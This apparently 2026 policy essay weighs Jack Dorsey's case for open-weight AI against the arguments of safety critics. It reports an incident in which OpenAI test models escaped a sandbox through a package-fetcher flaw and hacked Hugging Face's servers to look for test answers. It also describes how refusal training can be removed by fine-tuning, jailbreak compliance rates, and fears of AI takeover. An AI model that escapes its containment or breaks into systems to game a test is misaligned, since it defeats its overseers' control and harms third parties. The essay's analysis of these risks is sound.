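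Open models' low share of revenue is partly good news, since users keep the money. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving work to open models wherever they are better value would save about $25 billion a year. But revenue also pays for training new models. If customers keep paying closed labs for the hardest work, those labs can keep building the strongest models, while open developers still need sponsors.

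### Agents and standards

Mozilla argues that the software around a model now matters more than the model, because it determines what an AI system can see, remember and do. If so, goose may be Block's most important contribution to open-source AI.

In December 2025 Block handed goose to the Agentic AI Foundation, so it can no longer decide alone what happens to goose. Block had founded the organization with Anthropic and OpenAI inside the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell coding agents how a project works. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. A firm that connects its customer database through the protocol can change agents later without rebuilding the connection.

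Dorsey almost certainly counts OpenAI among his five companies, and he may count Anthropic too. Both had good reason to join the foundation, because a shared standard makes their closed models useful in more places. The foundation makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers, but it doesn't control the price of a closed model or who may use it.

Buzz, Block's workspace software, is built on Nostr, but each deployment relies on one central relay instead of the usual several. A company benefits from running its own relay because it no longer depends on an outside supplier such as Slack. Its employees benefit much less, because whoever runs the relay can shut them out of the conversation, with no other relay where colleagues are talking.

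Block's models are less open than its tools. The company has not published the weights of Dessa, the speech model it showed to safety researchers in October.

### Do large firms gain from openness?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that talk of openness can entrench large firms. Outsiders who download a model still lack the computing power, data and paid labour that went into it. The model's owner benefits from their improvements, and developers learn to work with the owner's tools. The owner can also present itself to lawmakers as a supporter of competition and ask for lighter rules.

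Meta's 2026 releases are a good example of this. Meta tells developers to customise Muse Spark Open with PyTorch, a programming framework it created, and in his August essay Zuckerberg asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models. Meta also owns WhatsApp and Instagram, where it can offer an assistant to billions of people without persuading them to download anything, and releasing open weights does not reduce its access to that audience.

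The best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that they show openness is not enough, but not that it makes concentration worse. Without open weights, Meta would still have its data centres and WhatsApp, while DeepSeek's customers could run its models only through DeepSeek. The growth of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai shows that newcomers can win customers from Google within months, and cheap open models limit what anyone can charge for simple work. Widder, Whittaker and West are right about computing power and the applications people use, but the 2026 evidence supports the reply on the price and terms of access.

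### Who gains inside a company?

On February 26, 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He told employees that the business was strong and that AI tools, combined with smaller and flatter teams, had changed how to build and run a company. He preferred one large cut to repeated rounds, which he thought would damage morale and trust. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Those who left got 20 weeks' pay, plus a week for each year of service, and six months of health care. Block's shares rose sharply after the announcement.

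AI may not be the only reason for the cut. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and Dorsey has acknowledged that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Openness explains even less, because a company can also reduce its staff with closed models. But Block had built goose, used it widely and could change it as it liked, so its employees had an agent about as open as any at a large company. That openness did not give them a say in whether the time goose saved would become shorter hours, higher pay or fewer jobs.

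Dorsey could answer that openness helps workers outside the company. Former Block engineers can use goose for free, run it on a cheap open model and build products that once needed a whole team. They are better off than if only employers had such tools, and some may start companies that compete with Block. But they would start without Cash App's users, payment records or licences to move money, and Block has no plans to open those.

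## What do safety-minded critics say, and how strong are the replies?

Safety researchers have rarely answered Dorsey by name. Critics of open weights are usually thinking of those who publish the models. For example, TIME's July 2024 article on Zuckerberg's open-source essay mentioned Dorsey's praise and quoted critics, but it was about Meta, which was publishing the models. The critics' arguments also apply to Dorsey because he defends the same practice.

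Fewer people campaign against open weights than supporters of open models tend to think. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI himself, wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its work.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out his company's reasons for not signing the Open Weights letter in July 2026. Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", he wrote, and models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that barring American businesses from Chinese open models would achieve little, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for:

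- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, the mass copying of stronger models through their answers;
- mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States, and he considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes the weights. Only the mandatory tests bear directly on open models. Alexander found the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei did not say what should happen to those models. If developers may not publish a model that fails, mandatory testing would in effect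 ban some of the strongest open models, though not open models in general.

### Nobody can recall published weights

If a developer discovers that its closed model is dangerous, it can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. A developer that has published the weights can only ask people to delete them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, has made a much stronger case against open weights than Anthropic has. In *AI #176 Part 2* (2026), under the heading "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", he argues that users can easily unlock anything a published model can do, use it for any purpose, or set it running on its own.

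Later that month, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz points out that open models cannot have such a switch and that the bill therefore leaves them out. He thinks no law can both let everyone publish any open model, whatever happens, and deal with catastrophic risks.

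Dorsey's side can reply that the benefit of open models is that no one can switch them off. The security researcher Niels Provos argued that outsiders can audit open weights and that no political order can revoke them, according to Noqta (2026). This concern had a recent precedent, since the US government had just used its power over Fable because of a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

The reply is strong for the models downloaded so far. Mowshowitz concedes that many of the feared harms did not arrive, that some critics demanded limits far too early, and that open-model advocates deserve credit for predicting this better than he did. He now places the start of serious risk "somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Mythos", two Anthropic models. But the reply gets weaker as models improve. A model that can't be revoked gives its user about the same independence whether it is weak or strong, while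 a mistaken release does more damage the more capable the model is.

### Anyone can remove the safeguards

Developers usually make a model refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals after it has acquired most of its knowledge. *The Open-Weight Problem* explains why this works poorly for open models. The training suppresses dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Someone who has downloaded the model can train it a little more on examples of compliance, and the refusals largely disappear. Companies that host closed models also run separate filters over requests and answers, but a person running an open model at home can leave the filters out.

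Some developers also put less work into refusals to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic cited the result in a policy essay that the blog gu-log (2026) summarises. The test measured how easily users can talk a model out of refusing, but not how well either group's models would hold up if someone retrained the weights.

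The most promising answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool.

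Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate biologists need. In the same July newsletter, Mowshowitz describes GRAM, a method meant to avoid this that Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tested. During training, GRAM sends what the model learns from dangerous material into separate compartments. A developer could keep the biology compartment for approved laboratories and publish the model without it. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with a small amount of malicious training data, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. They have not tested it on a frontier-sized model, and removing a compartment does not remove all of the model's ability in that area.

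Both methods work better for biological risks than for hacking. A model can write good code with little training on biological viruses, but finding and fixing a security hole takes most of the same skills as exploiting one. The methods also help only if developers choose to use them. Anthropic's essay says that only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on biological, chemical or nuclear risks.

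Supporters of open models add that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses. Mowshowitz replies that this argument comes from software, where people can read the code and correct a faulty line, and that it mostly fails for weights. He is right that people cannot read weights the way they read code. Researchers can still attack an open model without asking its maker, as O'Brien and colleagues attacked theirs, and warn everyone about the weaknesses they find. But they cannot make people who already have the old version replace it.

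### Wide access helps attackers

A model that explains something dangerous does little extra harm if the same explanation is in a library. People who defend open releases therefore ask about marginal risk, which is the expected harm a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and existing information already allow.

OpenAI used this reasoning before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and released it. Testing an altered version was sensible, because attackers would alter the model too. But OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba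 released models of similar ability without comparable tests.

The baseline is also a problem, because each release raises it for the next one. Suppose ten releases each make attackers 5% more effective than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model changed little, but together the releases have made attackers 63% more effective. Low marginal risk is a good reason not to restrict a model that is behind several others, but it is a poor basis for deciding how far open releases should go overall.

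Amodei's strongest example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best to produce and distribute. He therefore rejects the Open Weights signatories' view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, though he says tests should settle the question.

Alexander is less alarmed. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups killed no one, and he expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects a small attack to cause a panic and a ban well before anyone could carry out a huge one, and he would rather wait for that than use political influence on a ban now. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might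 be no small attack before a huge one becomes possible. A ban after the first attack would also leave the model that helped the attacker in circulation, even if it stopped the next one, so waiting is reasonable only if the world can live with that model permanently.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence on hacking comes from an accident at a closed lab. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had made them less likely to refuse such requests and placed them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype, found a previously unknown flaw in the program that fetched software packages for them and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing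 open models, to look for the test answers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI to investigate an attack before they knew who was behind it. They first tried commercial models, which blocked their requests to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords outside their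 systems.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Both have a point, because a leading closed lab lost control of its own models, and a downloaded model helped the victim when closed ones would not.

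Hugging Face's experience does not show that everyone should have the weights. The company wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access, so a closed supplier can help defenders if it approves them in time. But Hugging Face needed help before it had that approval, which is a practical example of Dorsey's complaint about permission.

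Critics can also cite the incident to support their case. The models attacked after OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests, and anyone can do the same to an open model. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

#### How long until open models can do this?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI cites that evaluation in its account of the break-in, and takes the break-in as a sign that these abilities carry over to real systems.

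Alexander estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for hacking, an open model could manage a similar break-in by early 2027. The gap is uncertain because Nagle and Yue's 13-week figure came from general benchmarks and closed labs have stronger unreleased models. Alexander finds the delay reassuring about an AI takeover, because people would have six months to prepare for dangerous open models, with warnings and help from closed ones if the closed ones are safe. The delay could also help against hacking if defenders used closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. That would protect companies that install repairs promptly, but a hospital with old software and two technicians may still have the same weaknesses six months later.

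### Many developers make a slowdown harder

Some people who build AI want to be able to slow it down. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison puts the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this distinction helped attract so many signatures.

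Amodei went further on September 12, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". In January he had thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on anyway. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, writes that Amodei changed his mind because labs were increasingly using AI to design the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

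Amodei restated his plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to bring in outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees, and he wants democratic governments to manage the pace of AI development with industry. He also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its chip controls. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

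Five companies can agree to slow down more easily than fifty, and a government can inspect them more easily. Many of the strongest open models come from China, so an agreement among American labs would not cover them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination will probably be necessary.

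Most people who download a model can use it but cannot build a much better one, because training takes enormous computing power. A slowdown would therefore depend mainly on the few organisations with huge data centres, whether or not they publish their weights. Alexander recalls that, before this was clear, he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined that anyone with the program could improve it and become a rival lab.

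Open developers also learn from the leaders. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that slowing the American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere. Amodei's account of distillation supports this. He thinks distillation brings Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, and that they could not get that close with their own chips alone. But a follower can keep catching up after the leader slows down. Once it has caught up, its pace depends on its own research, and nobody knows how fast that would be.

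Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch Bluesky, argued the opposite on the day Amodei's September essay came out. *An open letter to Dario* (2026) proposes a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public, which Gold said would slow the race. The law probably would reduce the reward for building a stronger model, because competitors could sell the same model the next day. But companies could keep their best models for internal use, including AI research, and nobody could withdraw the dangerous abilities of the models they did release. Gold's law might slow development while making the other three problems worse.

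China may limit open models for its own reasons. Mowshowitz quotes a Reuters report that Beijing was considering curbs on foreign access to the country's best models. Chinese legal experts had discussed a system in which developers could publish basic models after a simple filing, more advanced models would be reviewed, and the most sensitive would be kept from the public. Such a system would make an international agreement easier to reach and cut off many of the models Dorsey's case relies on.

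### Where Dorsey and the critics agree

In September 2026, Dorsey reportedly supported independent testing, a central demand of the critics. Amodei's evaluators could also examine unreleased models, which people who download open models cannot do. But the public would have to trust those evaluators, whereas anyone with the right skills can test an open model.

Amodei still thinks a pause is unrealistic, as Dorsey said in 2023, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible. Amodei also accepts the Open Weights signatories' proposal for targeted legal and commercial rules on distillation, so he is closer to Block on that issue than the public quarrel suggests.

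The two sides are further apart on who may develop AI at all. Chip controls let a government decide who can train a strong model, and Amodei's November proposals include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Neither fits easily into "narrowly justified" restrictions on technology that is otherwise free for anyone to use. A ban on publishing a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons would fit much better.

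Amodei and Dorsey would probably disagree about what to do when test results were unclear. If a laboratory could not establish whether an open model would help someone start a pandemic, Amodei's reasoning would support keeping the weights private until it could, while Dorsey's would support publishing them unless the government could show a specific danger.
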